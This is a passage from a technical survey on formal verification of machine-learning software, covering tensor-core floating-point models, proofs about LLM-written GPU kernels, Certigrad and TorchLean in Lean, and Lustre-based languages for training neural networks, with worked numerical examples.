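The model can also test claims about algorithms. Two published methods combine several 16-bit products to imitate 32-bit multiplication, and the newer one is slower but designed to be more accurate. In less than five minutes, the solver found an input on which the newer method is less accurate. Larger questions were too hard for the solvers, such as confirming within six hours how many extra digits Ampere needs to add nine terms, so this approach is still far from able to analyse a complete kernel.

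Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, build software models of the tensor cores in eleven GPUs, including recent ones with 8-bit formats. They compare each model with the hardware on ten million random inputs and refine it until the results match bit for bit. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) does the same for three generations of AMD's equivalent units, which also depart from IEEE 754. But even 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ inputs, so a proof based on any of these models would still depend on the model being right on untested inputs.

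### Proofs about 32-bit results

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) presents proofs that take rounding into account. For each of 30 selected KernelBench tasks, a language model writes a CUDA kernel, and a fixed translator turns it into a sequential program in Lean. An SMT solver or a second language-model agent then tries to prove that this program returns the same 32-bit values as a reference. The reference comes from *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which lets the same definition run on real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. VerCors separately checks the parallel kernel for races and invalid memory accesses.

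| Language model | Same result (Lean) | Safe (VerCors) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Each model had only one run, so the difference between them may partly be chance. The Lean result covers only the sequential version, and nobody has proved that the translation preserves what the CUDA kernel does. The system trusts the SMT solver's answers, although the paper's abstract claims that Lean's kernel checks every floating-point proof.

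Functions such as exp need special treatment because IEEE 754 does not require correctly rounded results for them. Browne and colleagues treat exp as an unknown function that is the same in the kernel and the reference. If the reference computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a kernel written the same way matches it, but one that computes exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) does not, even though the two formulas are equal over the reals. Their checker also rejected a kernel that called a faster, less accurate version of exp.

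Some of the differences it finds are tiny. One rejected kernel's ReLU returned −0 for the input −0, whereas the reference returns +0. Another computed the largest entry of a row for softmax with a function that ignores NaN, the value that marks an invalid result, whereas the reference passes NaN on. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine mismatch, but in softmax the NaN would still reach every output through the sum in the denominator. The proof can't use this fact because it assumes nothing about exp, not even that exp of NaN is NaN.

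The more serious restriction is on speed, because the reference for a matrix product fixes the order of addition. A kernel that splits the sum among threads would generally fail verification, even if it were more accurate. The proofs also don't show that a kernel agrees bit for bit with PyTorch on a GPU, because the library PyTorch calls may add in a different order.

### Deterministic inference and training

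A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same result. GPU programs often aren't, because the number of requests a server processes together (the batch size) can change how kernels split their sums. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. They then wrote kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

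Determinism also slows training. *DASH* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, reports that the deterministic gradient calculation in FlashAttention-3 can have up to 37.9% lower throughput than the ordinary one. Threads normally add their contributions to a gradient as soon as they are ready, but in the deterministic version they must add them in a fixed order, so some have to wait. Better scheduling recovers part of the lost throughput. The figure applies only to the attention gradient, so a whole training run would slow down less.

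Fixing the order of operations makes verification much simpler. Szász and colleagues show that interval analysis becomes practically sound if it follows the deployed program's exact order, precision and rounding, which is possible only if the order is fixed and known. Tests can also be stricter. If two versions of a program should perform the same operations in the same order, engineers can require bit-identical results and treat any difference as a bug, without choosing a tolerance.

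Determinism doesn't make the results correct, though. The faulty `sum4` with a minus sign in its last line returns the same wrong number on every run, so a test that only compares runs will never find the mistake.

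## What does a framework written inside a proof assistant guarantee?

Most of the tools described so far build a mathematical model of existing software. Both the model and the translation that produces it can be wrong. A few groups have tried to avoid these errors by writing the machine learning framework in a proof assistant, so that the code that runs a network and the theorems about it use the same definitions.

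### Certigrad and gradients that are right on average

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, presented an early system of this kind. They wrote Certigrad in Lean to train stochastic computation graphs, in which some nodes draw random numbers. The loss of such a graph is its average cost over all possible draws, but a training step only sees the draws it happens to make. Their main theorem is that the sampled gradients are nevertheless right on average:

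$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big].$$

Suppose a node adds noise to a parameter θ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the cost is the square of the result. For θ = 3, the cost is 16 or 4, and the sampled gradient is 8 or 4. The average gradient is 6, which is the derivative of the average cost θ² + 1. No single sample equals 6, so a test would need many samples to detect a small error.

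Selsam's team used the proof to debug their code. In a small demonstration, they incorrectly give the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness claim to the false equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right-hand side is the correct derivative. While proving Certigrad itself correct, they found two errors in the short piece of code that reuses intermediate results.

The theorem requires that nodes have unique names, that the relevant derivatives and integrals exist, and that moving a derivative inside an integral is valid. A separate program proves these conditions for particular models, including a small variational autoencoder for images.

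Certigrad's developers also assumed standard facts about real numbers and integrals instead of proving them. This is risky because one false assumption makes everything provable. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 gives 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The developers deliberately left some conditions on integrals out of the first draft. When they added them later, the theorem needed two more conditions, but the program did not change.

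To run, Certigrad replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers and the proved tensor operations with Eigen, an ordinary C++ library. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took only 7% longer than in TensorFlow on two processor cores. But most of that time was spent on matrix multiplication, which ran in Eigen's unproved code.

### Shapes as part of the type

TorchLean is a much broader framework, written in the current version of Lean. Users can define a network, train it and prove theorems about it. Every tensor's type includes its shape. George and colleagues define a vector with n entries as a function from the positions 0 to n − 1 to numbers, a matrix as a function from row positions to vectors, and tensors with more dimensions in the same way. This definition suits proofs better than computation, so the framework can also convert a tensor into an ordinary array.

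The following model, adapted from an example in the project's documentation, does not type-check:

```lean
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 8,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 4 1
  ]
```

The first layer turns two numbers into eight and ReLU outputs the same number of values, but the last layer takes four. Lean rejects the definition before anything runs. PyTorch would build the equivalent model and raise an error only when the first input reached the last layer.

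TorchLean also prevents the broadcasting mistake in which the small model's b was a column instead of a vector. Programs must stretch tensors explicitly, so they can't add tensors of shapes [2] and [2, 1] by accident. But a program that confuses the model's W with its transpose still type-checks, because both are 2 × 2 matrices.

### One graph with several kinds of numbers

TorchLean can lower a model to a graph of numbered nodes. Each node records its operation, its output shape and the earlier nodes it reads. No node can depend on a later one, so evaluation always finishes, and the graph G defines a mathematical function ⟦G⟧. Such a graph cannot contain branches or loops that depend on the data. The earlier function that returns x or −x depending on a sum therefore has no such graph unless it is rewritten, and a recurrent network needs a fixed number of steps.

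The user can choose what kind of numbers flow through the graph. Take a graph that adds 1 to its input and then applies ReLU:

| Numbers | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 100,000,000 | 100,000,001 |
| 32-bit floating point | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Intervals with 32-bit endpoints | [99,999,992, 100,000,000] | [99,999,992, 100,000,008] |

In the last row, the exact endpoints are 99,999,993 and 100,000,001, but the 32-bit format cannot store either. Rounding the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up keeps every exact result inside the interval.

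Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast, but Lean's proof checker cannot verify claims about them because code outside Lean's logic implements them. George's team therefore defined 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean itself, bit by bit, and proved that its basic operations give the correctly rounded result as long as no value overflows or becomes invalid. A theorem about deployed code must still state the assumption that the chip follows the same definition.

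The step from program to graph is only partly proved. For a restricted class of programs that compute outputs but not gradients, TorchLean proves that the graph gives the same result as the program, including the same errors. It leaves a theorem about arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work. For programs that run one operation at a time, it proves that each completed run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients.

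### The theorem about gradients

Frameworks compute gradients by reverse-mode differentiation, the backward use of the chain rule. Let D⟦G⟧(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the graph's outputs with respect to its inputs. Let s list how fast the loss changes with each output. George and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{backprop}(G,x,s)=\big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\mathsf T}s.$$

The theorem requires a graph whose tensor shapes are compatible, arithmetic on real numbers, and a correct derivative rule for every node. For ReLU and similar functions, the rule only has to be correct at the point where the program evaluates it.

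The small model without its loss is a graph with two nodes, z = Wx + b and y = ReLU(z). For x = (1, 2), they give z = (−2.5, 2.5) and y = (0, 2.5). With the target (0, 2), the loss changes with the outputs at the rates s = (0, 0.5). The backward pass has two steps:

1. The ReLU node multiplies each entry of s by 0 if the matching entry of z is negative and by 1 if it is positive. This gives (0, 0.5).
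2. The linear node multiplies the result by the transpose of W, which gives (0.25, 0.5).

We can check this directly. Near this input, the outputs are 0 and 0.5x₁ + x₂, so the derivative matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying its transpose by s also gives (0.25, 0.5). Treating W as another input gives the gradient used in training.

The proof adds one node at a time and applies the chain rule. If several nodes use the same value, the backward pass has to add their contributions. For x · x at x = 3, each use of x contributes 3, and the sum is the correct derivative, 6.

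Part of the proof is an identity between forward and backward differentiation. When a small change δ is propagated forward through the graph, the dot product of the result with s must equal the dot product of δ with the result of propagating s backward. For δ = (1, 0), the forward pass gives (0, 0.5), and both dot products are 0.25.

This identity can't be right as stated, because the paper states it for every number type that supports the required operations, including floating-point numbers. Suppose a node multiplies its input by 10³⁰, with δ = 10³⁰ and s = 10⁻³⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, the forward calculation overflows to infinity, while the backward one gives about 10³⁰. This doesn't affect the full gradient theorem, which covers only real numbers.

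The paper's derivative proofs cover operations including convolution, softmax and basic attention, but not complete GPT models. In the project's newer documentation, George and colleagues report a derivative proof for each of the 166 inputs of the operators that take a fixed number of inputs, and a separate theorem for concatenation. The command that registers a proof rejects empty theorems such as "backward equals backward", which would be true even if the gradient were wrong.

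### Where ReLU has no derivative

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at zero, and the gradient theorem does not apply when an entry of z is exactly zero. This happens in practice. If all inputs to a layer are zero and its biases are still at their initial value of zero, every number it passes to ReLU is zero.

A program still has to return something. Frameworks usually treat the slope at zero as 0, and this convention can give a wrong gradient even for a smooth function. Take

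$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This function equals x everywhere, so its derivative is always 1. At x = 0, though, the convention gives both ReLU nodes a slope of 0, so backpropagation returns 0.

TorchLean fixes one convention for each such point and proves which value the program returns there, without claiming that this value is a derivative. Similar conditions apply to the maximum of two equal numbers, to division by zero and to the logarithm of a number that isn't positive. George's team leaves open whether the conventions form a valid generalised derivative. One wrong gradient at an isolated point probably matters little in training, but it could matter a great deal in a safety proof that relies on a derivative throughout a region.

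### Checking another program's work

TorchLean can also check the results of specialised solvers, whose bound calculations are stronger than its own. A solver writes a certificate, a file with bounds for the nodes of the graph. Lean recomputes the bounds node by node and compares them with those in the certificate, so the check doesn't depend on how the solver found them.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The method CROWN encloses the output y between two straight lines:

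$$\alpha z\ \le\ y\ \le\ 0.75z+0.75.$$

The upper line passes through the exact outputs at both ends, 0 and 3. The lower line is valid for every α between 0 and 1, but some choices give tighter bounds on the final output. However long a solver searches for a good α, the checker only has to confirm that α is between 0 and 1. The checker rejects a certificate that marks this ReLU as always active, meaning y = z, because z can be negative.

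Solvers often divide the input region into smaller pieces and bound the output on each. The checker must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole region, because a counterexample could lie in a part they miss.

In the project's documentation, George and colleagues distinguish an accepted certificate from a proof. Acceptance only means that the checker, a program written in Lean, returned "true". Showing that the network has the property also requires a theorem that the checker never accepts a false certificate. For a Lean proof about the particular network, Lean's kernel must confirm that the checker accepted that certificate, which it can't do if the calculation uses Lean's fast built-in numbers.

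In Vehicle's example of the car in a crosswind, Agda accepts the solver's result about the controller without rechecking it, so the solver is part of the trusted computing base. In return, Vehicle can use any result its solver can produce, while TorchLean needs a certificate in a form it can check. Vehicle also covers the scaling of the network's inputs, which TorchLean covers only if someone includes it in the graph.

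Achim Brucker and Amy Stell took a third approach in 2023. They import a trained feedforward network from TensorFlow into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and prove properties of it there. Their main example is a network that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. The proofs need no outside solver, but proof assistants alone have handled only small networks. Isabelle also cannot check whether the imported network matches the one TensorFlow runs. Because they start from a trained network, they don't prove anything about the gradients used to train it.

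### Experiments on small networks

The simplest experiment in the TorchLean paper uses a linear classifier for handwritten digits, with 64 inputs and ten outputs. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318, the Lean checker confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 per input could alter the answer. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

A harder test used 30 problems from a competition for neural network verifiers. The networks are fully connected classifiers for MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits.

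| Method | Where it ran | Properties established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported values of α | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| CROWN with optimised α | External, processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| CROWN with optimised α | External, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external results count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked their certificates. The paper's "Lean-verified" label for the first three rows is too strong. The Lean program used built-in 64-bit numbers for speed, so the kernel did not check the calculations, and rounding could make a bound slightly too tight.

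Another experiment used a controller network of width 100 and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that should fall over time. One step of the procedure searches for states in which it doesn't fall. Starting from ten candidates, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and flagged nine. TorchLean, using the 32-bit arithmetic defined in Lean, took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, and flagged seven. The different counts suggest that the two searches did not behave identically.

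George's team also verified networks trained to satisfy equations from physics. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the checker combines bounds on the network's output and its derivatives into a bound on how badly the network violates the equation. One of these is a second derivative, which the gradient theorem does not cover, so the team wrote a separate calculation for it.

TorchLean can also train GPT-style language models, image models and reinforcement learning agents, partly on GPUs. These examples show that the framework can express such programs, but the resulting models were not verified.

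### A collection of semantic bugs

TorchLean comes with a "Bug Zoo", a set of small tests for programs that run normally but compute something other than what their author meant. The paper describes three in detail.

A program can add a bias along the wrong dimension and still return a matrix of the right shape. Suppose the output before the bias is added, X, is a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros with one row per example, and the bias b is (10, 20). Each row of the result Y should be (10, 20), but the faulty program returns the rows (10, 10) and (20, 20). A type that records only the shape can't distinguish the two results, so a proof of correctness has to use the formula Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ + bⱼ.

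Another test concerns the causal mask, which stops a language model from using later tokens. If the mask is faulty, the model can have access to the token it should predict, and its training loss is then misleadingly low. The matching theorem is that adding tokens at the end of a text does not change the outputs for earlier positions.

A program that computes log(eᵃ + eᵇ) directly returns infinity for a = b = 1000, because the exponentials overflow in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting the larger input from both inputs first and adding it back at the end gives the correct value, about 1000.69. Both versions are correct over the real numbers, so a proof over the reals does not rule out the overflow.

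Other tests cover mismatched tokenizers, stale caches, padding rules and errors in importing graphs. The collection shows which kinds of mistakes a specification can express. TorchLean's developers built the examples for this purpose, so they don't indicate how many errors TorchLean would catch in an existing project.

### How much of a running model do the theorems cover?

George and colleagues write that their design has no "export step" between the model as written and the model as analysed. This holds for a model defined in TorchLean and then lowered to a graph, within the limits of the proved translation, but not for all of their own experiments. They trained the physics networks in Python and loaded the weights into Lean from a file, and they used a Python script to convert the competition's ONNX networks. The guarantee depends on how the model gets into Lean and on what runs it afterwards.

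| How the model runs | What Lean establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| In Lean, with arithmetic defined in Lean | Shapes, the meaning of the graph, gradients over the reals | Lean's compiler, the C code for tensors, the processor |
| In Lean, on a GPU | The same theorems about the graph | PyTorch's C++ library LibTorch, which computes every value and local gradient |
| In PyTorch or JAX, through TorchLean's Python package | The captured graph has valid structure and types | Whether the graph matches the Python program; all execution and gradients |

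TorchLean's Python package is the easiest part to misread. A programmer puts `@torchlean.compile` above an existing PyTorch model, and the first call produces a report with an "ok" entry. According to the documentation, that entry does not prove that the graph matches the Python code. PyTorch runs the model with its own automatic differentiation, so TorchLean's gradient theorem doesn't apply to that run.

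TorchLean declares each GPU operation as a function with a Lean type, but the function's body is C++ or CUDA code that Lean never examines. The theorem about FlashAttention has the same limit. The simplified code printed in the paper defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention, and the settings for splitting the work into tiles have no effect. Lean can therefore prove the two equal immediately, but the proof does not rule out an error in a kernel that uses tiles. A newer part of the project bounds the rounding error of FlashAttention's running softmax calculation, which is more informative but also doesn't cover the GPU code.

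By this measure, TorchLean does not provide end-to-end verification from source code to chip. Running everything in Lean comes closest, but it can be very slow, as the controller experiment showed. TorchLean's more practical contribution is to make the remaining assumptions explicit. A kernel verifier could try to prove one of them, such as the assumption that a particular CUDA matrix product matches TorchLean's definition.

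*Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, a project that accompanies a forthcoming book on verified deep learning, generates one StableHLO graph for a whole training step, including the loss, the gradients and the weight update, and proves the gradients correct over the reals. The program runs without Python or an automatic differentiation library, so neither can introduce an error at runtime. But the proof does not cover the compiler that turns StableHLO into machine code, so an error like XLA's 8-bit overflow could still corrupt a training step.

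## Can neural networks be rewritten in a synchronous language?

Researchers have written recurrent networks, mixtures of experts and complete training loops in languages based on Lustre, a synchronous language from the 1980s, but so far only as small examples. These programs also specify when to make the next call, which values to carry over and whether to update the weights. A captured graph usually leaves these decisions to ordinary Python, whereas in Lustre they are part of the program that the compiler checks.

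Lustre's usual applications include embedded controllers and railway signals, according to *Secure Information Flow Typing in LUSTRE* (2022). A commercial version is called Scade.

### A recurrent layer and two experts

A Lustre program runs in cycles. In each cycle, it reads its inputs and computes its outputs. Every variable is a stream with at most one value per cycle. A node is a group of equations that other parts of the program can use, like a function that can keep values between calls. The programmer can write the equations in any order because the compiler works out which values depend on which.

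Potop Butucaru, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Bidirectional Reactive Programming for Machine Learning*, reduce the language to four primitives:

- Function application works on the values of the current cycle. For example, `x + y` adds the current x to the current y.
- `0 fby x` ("0 followed by x") gives 0 the first time x has a value, and from then on the previous value of x.
- `x when c` keeps x in the cycles where c is true. In the other cycles the result is absent.
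- `merge c x y` takes x where c is true and y where c is false. Each of the two must be absent where the other is needed.

A simple recurrent layer needs only the first two. In slightly simplified notation:

```
node layer(x) -> (h)
  h = relu(x + 0.5 * prev);
  prev = 0.0 fby h;
```

For the inputs 2, 1 and 4, the first output is 2, the second is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the third is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. A real layer has weight matrices instead of the factors 1 and 0.5. Potop Butucaru's team writes an LSTM, a widely used recurrent layer, in the same way with two `fby` equations.

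A mixture of two experts uses `when` and `merge`:

```
node mixture(x) -> (y)
  c = x > 0.0;
  a = expert1(x when c);
  b = expert2(x when not c);
  y = merge c a b;
```

Suppose the first expert doubles its input and the second changes its sign:

| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| c | true | false | true |
| a | 6 | absent | 8 |
| b | absent | 1 | absent |
| y | 6 | 1 | 8 |

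If an expert's input is absent in a cycle, the expert doesn't run and its memory stays unchanged. If the first expert returned the sum of all its inputs so far, it would return 3 in cycle 0 and 7 in cycle 2.

In the paper's more realistic mixture, a gating network gives every expert a weight, and only experts with nonzero weights run. The program uses zeros as the outputs of the experts that didn't run, then adds up the weighted outputs. With weights 0.75 and 0.25 and outputs 8 and 4, the result is 7. With weights 1 and 0, only the first expert runs.

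### What the restrictions buy

Lustre has no general recursion and no higher-order functions, so a node cannot call itself and a stream cannot carry nodes as values. The compiler can therefore identify every node and every `fby` equation before the program starts.

The result is deterministic because each variable has exactly one equation, and each primitive always gives the same result for the same inputs and stored values. Independent equations can run in any order or in parallel, since none can overwrite another's result.

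The program also cannot deadlock. In `layer`, h depends on prev and prev depends on h, but `fby` supplies the h of the previous cycle, which is already known. Computing h from the equation `h = relu(x + 0.5 * h)` would require the current value of h. The compiler rejects any dependency loop that does not pass through an `fby`.

Memory is bounded because each `fby` stores one value and the number of `fby` equations is fixed. `layer` stores one number however long it runs, whereas a Python version that appends every h to a list needs more memory with each call. If a node could call itself, each level of recursion could add another `fby`, and the total would depend on the input. Passing nodes as values in a stream could add memory in the same way.

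This could prevent some of the training failures described earlier. Amazon's engineers found a resumed training run that had not restored the optimizer's step count. In Lustre, an `fby` equation would define the step count, and a compiler could save and restore the values of all such equations automatically. Potop Butucaru's team does not cover saving and loading in its paper, so this is still only a possibility.

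### Clocks and a sum that the compiler rejects

Bounded memory also depends on values arriving in the right cycles. Consider the equation

```
y = x + (x when c);
```

| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | true | false | true | false |
| x when c | 1 | absent | 3 | absent |

In cycle 1, the addition has only one of its two operands. The program could keep the 2 in a queue until the next value of `x when c` arrives, and then compute 2 + 3. But if `c` is true in every second cycle, the queue will hold 500 values after 1,000 cycles. Kahn process networks, an older model in which parallel programs exchange streams through queues, allow such a queue to grow without limit.

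Lustre prevents it with clocks. A clock is a type that states in which cycles a variable has a value, and Pouzet (2008), in *Synchrony and Clocks in Kahn Process Networks*, describes the clock calculus as a dedicated type system for checking this. Let ck be the unknown clock of x. Then `x when c` has the clock "ck on c", meaning those cycles of ck in which c is true. An addition requires both operands to have the same clock, so the compiler has to solve

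$$ck = ck\ \text{on}\ c.$$

No clock satisfies this equation, because the right side always has one more condition than the left. The compiler rejects the program without running it. The programmer can fix the program by specifying what should happen in the other cycles. For example, `x + merge c (x when c) 0` gives 2, 2, 6 and 4.

The compiler compares the conditions by name without working out their values, so it would reject the original equation even if c were always true and the program could run safely. In the terms of the first section, the check is sound but incomplete.

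### Reading values from the next cycle

Ordinary Lustre can express inference with a recurrent network, and it can express training for many networks without recurrence. But some training methods need values from later cycles. Potop Butucaru and colleagues classify networks by what they need:

| Network | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no batch normalization | No memory | Memory of earlier cycles |
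| Feedforward with batch normalization | No memory | Earlier and later cycles |
| Recurrent | Memory of earlier cycles | Earlier and later cycles |
| Bidirectional recurrent | Earlier and later cycles | Earlier and later cycles |

Their language, R(ML)² (Reactive Machine Learning Meta Language), adds one primitive, `post`, to Lustre's four. `post x` gives the value that x will have the next time it is present, so for a stream that begins 5, 7, 9, `post x` begins 7, 9. Delaying a stream by one cycle and then applying `post` gives back the original, but applying `post` before the delay loses the first value.

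Batch normalization subtracts the average of a batch from each example and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If the examples arrive one per cycle, the program can't normalize the first until it has seen the last. It can compute the average in the last cycle and send it back with this node:

```
node backfill(i, end) -> (o)
  o = merge end (i when end) ((post o) when not end);
```

For a batch of 0 and 4, the running average is 0 after the first example and 2 after the second. At the end of the batch, o takes the value 2. In the cycle before, o takes its own next value, which is 2, so the program can subtract the correct average from both examples.

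Backpropagation through time, the standard method for training recurrent networks, needs `post` for a similar reason. In `layer`, each output affects the next, so the effect of an early output on the loss depends on what happens later. Suppose a training sequence consists of the inputs 2, 1 and 4, and that the loss changes with the last output at a rate of 1. All outputs are positive, so ReLU lets the gradient through unchanged. Let s be the rate at the end of the sequence and g the rate at which the loss changes with h in each cycle:

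```
g = merge end (s when end) ((0.5 * post g) when not end);
```

The last g is 1, the one before it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the first is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To obtain the gradient for the recurrent weight, which is 0.5 here, the program multiplies each g by the previous output and adds the products:

$$0.25\times0+0.5\times2+1\times2=3.$$

We can check this by writing the last output as 4 + u(1 + 2u), where u is the weight. Its derivative is 1 + 4u, which is 3 at u = 0.5. The program has to collect the products over the whole sequence, change the weight once, and reset `prev` before the next sequence.

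Unlike PyTorch, R(ML)² needs no separate record of the forward pass, because its gradient equations refer directly to the streams. The implementation still has to store the streams' values for as long as later equations need them.

### How far ahead may a program look?

`post` makes it possible to write programs that never produce anything:

```
node stuck() -> (o)
  o = post u;
  u = o + 1;
```

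The first value of o depends on the second, the second on the third, and so on, so no value is ever known. In `backfill` this can't happen as long as `end` keeps becoming true, because each time it does, o takes a value from the current cycle. Potop Butucaru's team requires that in every program with such a loop, each chain of dependence on future values eventually ends.

The exact definition compares two ways of running a program P. Let P(m) be its result in cycle m, and let P(m, h) be the result if the calculation may look no further than cycle h. A program is causal if

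$$\forall m\ \exists z:\quad P(m)=P(m,\,m+z).$$

This allows a different look-ahead z for each cycle. A program is bounded reactive if its calculations finish and one look-ahead is enough for all cycles:

$$\exists Z\ \forall m:\quad P(m)=P(m,\,m+Z).$$

An interpreter then has to keep at most Z + 1 cycles of each stream. If no training sequence is longer than three cycles, Z is 2. If the sequence lengths grow forever (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), the program is causal, but it needs more and more memory.

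A compiler cannot determine from the program alone whether an outside signal such as `end` will arrive in time, so whoever supplies the data has to guarantee a maximum sequence length. Looking ahead also delays results, since a value that depends on the next 99 cycles isn't available until they have passed. This delay is harmless in training but usually unacceptable in a controller that has to act in every cycle.

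The language needed a new mathematical definition because the usual ones assume that a stream grows only at its end. For the batch of 0 and 4, `backfill` computes the second value of o before the first. Under Kahn's definition, the program would have to produce the first value before the second, and it would wait forever. The new definition treats each cycle separately, marking every variable there as unknown, absent, an ordinary value or an error, so a calculation can fill in later cycles before earlier ones.

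### One training step

The main example in Potop Butucaru and colleagues is a network that multiplies its input i by a parameter k, adds a parameter b and squares the result. During training, a parameter is an `fby` equation to which the program adds corrections:

```
node param(init, bp, d) -> (p)
  p = init fby next;
  next = p + merge bp d 0.0;

node dense(i, bp, dx) -> (x)
  k = param(1.0, bp, dk);
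  b = param(0.0, bp, db);
  x = k * i + b;
  dk = (i when bp) * dx;
  db = dx;
```

The signal `bp` is true in cycles that train the network. `dx` is the correction that arrives from the squaring layer, and `dk` and `db` are the resulting corrections to the two parameters. Suppose k = 1, b = 0 and i = 2, the target is 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. One cycle works as follows:

1. The first layer computes x = 1 × 2 + 0 = 2.
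2. The second layer squares this and returns 4.
3. The squared error is (4 − 1)², and its derivative is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. Multiplying by the negative learning rate gives −0.06.
4. The derivative of x² is 2x = 4, so the squaring layer sends back −0.06 × 4 = −0.24.
5. The first layer computes the correction 2 × (−0.24) = −0.48 for k and −0.24 for b.
6. In the next cycle, `fby` supplies the new values k = 0.52 and b = −0.24.

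If the next input is the same, x is 0.8 and the output is 0.64, so the squared error falls from 9 to about 0.13. The update doesn't need `post`, because everything it uses is available within one cycle.

When `bp` is false, `merge` adds zero and the parameters keep their values. The same program can therefore be used for training, inference, or reinforcement learning, which alternates between the two.

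The code above differs from the printed version only in `dk`, which the paper computes as `i * dx`. `i` has a value in every cycle, but `dx` has one only in training cycles, which is the same mismatch as in `x + (x when c)`. This causes no trouble if every cycle is a training cycle, but under the language's rules it is an error once some cycles only run inference. The paper leaves clocks out for brevity, and the slip illustrates why a compiler should check them.

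The programmer needs `post` if the two layers are split between two devices. An `fby` between the layers lets the second one work on the result of the previous cycle. The correction −0.24 then appears in cycle 1 but belongs to the input from cycle 0, and `post` moves it back. The equations guarantee that each correction is paired with the right input. They also make k in cycle 1 depend on a correction from the second layer in that same cycle. If every cycle trains the network, the first layer has to wait for the second, so splitting the layers brings little benefit.

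### Training a mixture of experts

Ordinary Lustre rejects the natural way of combining a mixture of experts with training. A new clock calculus from July 2026, CC-new, accepts it.

Let c be true when the gating network selects a certain expert, and let `bp` be true in training cycles. To train the expert's weights, the program has to multiply the expert's input by the correction that comes back from the loss:

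| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selected (c) | true | true | false | false |
| Training (`bp`) | true | false | true | false |
| Input, sampled by c | present | present | absent | absent |
| The same input, then sampled by `bp` | present | absent | absent | absent |
| Correction, sampled by `bp` | present | absent | present | absent |
| The same correction, then sampled by c | present | absent | absent | absent |

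The input reaches the expert only if the gating network has selected it, and the program then keeps the input only if it is training. The correction exists only in training cycles, and the program then passes it on only if the expert was selected. At the end, both are present in cycle 0 and nowhere else, so the program can safely multiply them. But their clocks are

$$\text{base on }c\text{ on }(bp\text{ when }c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{base on }bp\text{ on }(c\text{ when }bp).$$

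The base clock ticks in every cycle. Each condition in brackets needs its own `when` because a condition must be present in the same cycles as the stream it samples. Lustre's clock calculus treats the order of the conditions as part of the type, so it finds two different clocks and rejects the multiplication.

A programmer can get around this by filling the correction with zeros and sampling it again in the other order, as in `((merge bp d 0.0) when c) when (bp when c)`, but this makes the program harder to read and creates values in cycles where they aren't needed.

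CC-new compares only the base clock and the set of conditions. Here both clocks have the same base and the same set of conditions, {c, bp}, so it accepts the multiplication. It still rejects `x + (x when c)`, because one side has no condition and the other has c.

It allows only some changes of order. If the expert computes a signal r, then r exists only in the cycles where the expert runs. The program can sample a stream by c and then by r, but not by r first, because r has no value in the other cycles. CC-new checks that every condition is available where the program uses it.

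The new calculus also doesn't recognize when conditions are logically equivalent. If a programmer defines `both = c and bp`, then `x when both` is present in the right cycles, but its set of conditions is {both}, so it still has a different clock. Recognizing that these clocks are equal would in general require a solver for Boolean formulas. CC-new rejects some valid programs, but its check is faster and its error messages are easier to explain.

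### What the proofs cover

The evidence for these languages consists partly of mathematical proofs and partly of small implementations:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bounded reactive R(ML)² programs need only bounded memory | Brief proof on paper |
| The evaluation algorithm for R(ML)² follows the language's operational definition | Proof on paper |
| The two mathematical definitions of R(ML)² agree | Conjecture |
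| The generated training code computes the right gradient | Examples |
| CC-new infers only valid clocks, and finds one whenever one exists | Proof on paper |
| The compilers work as intended | Prototypes |

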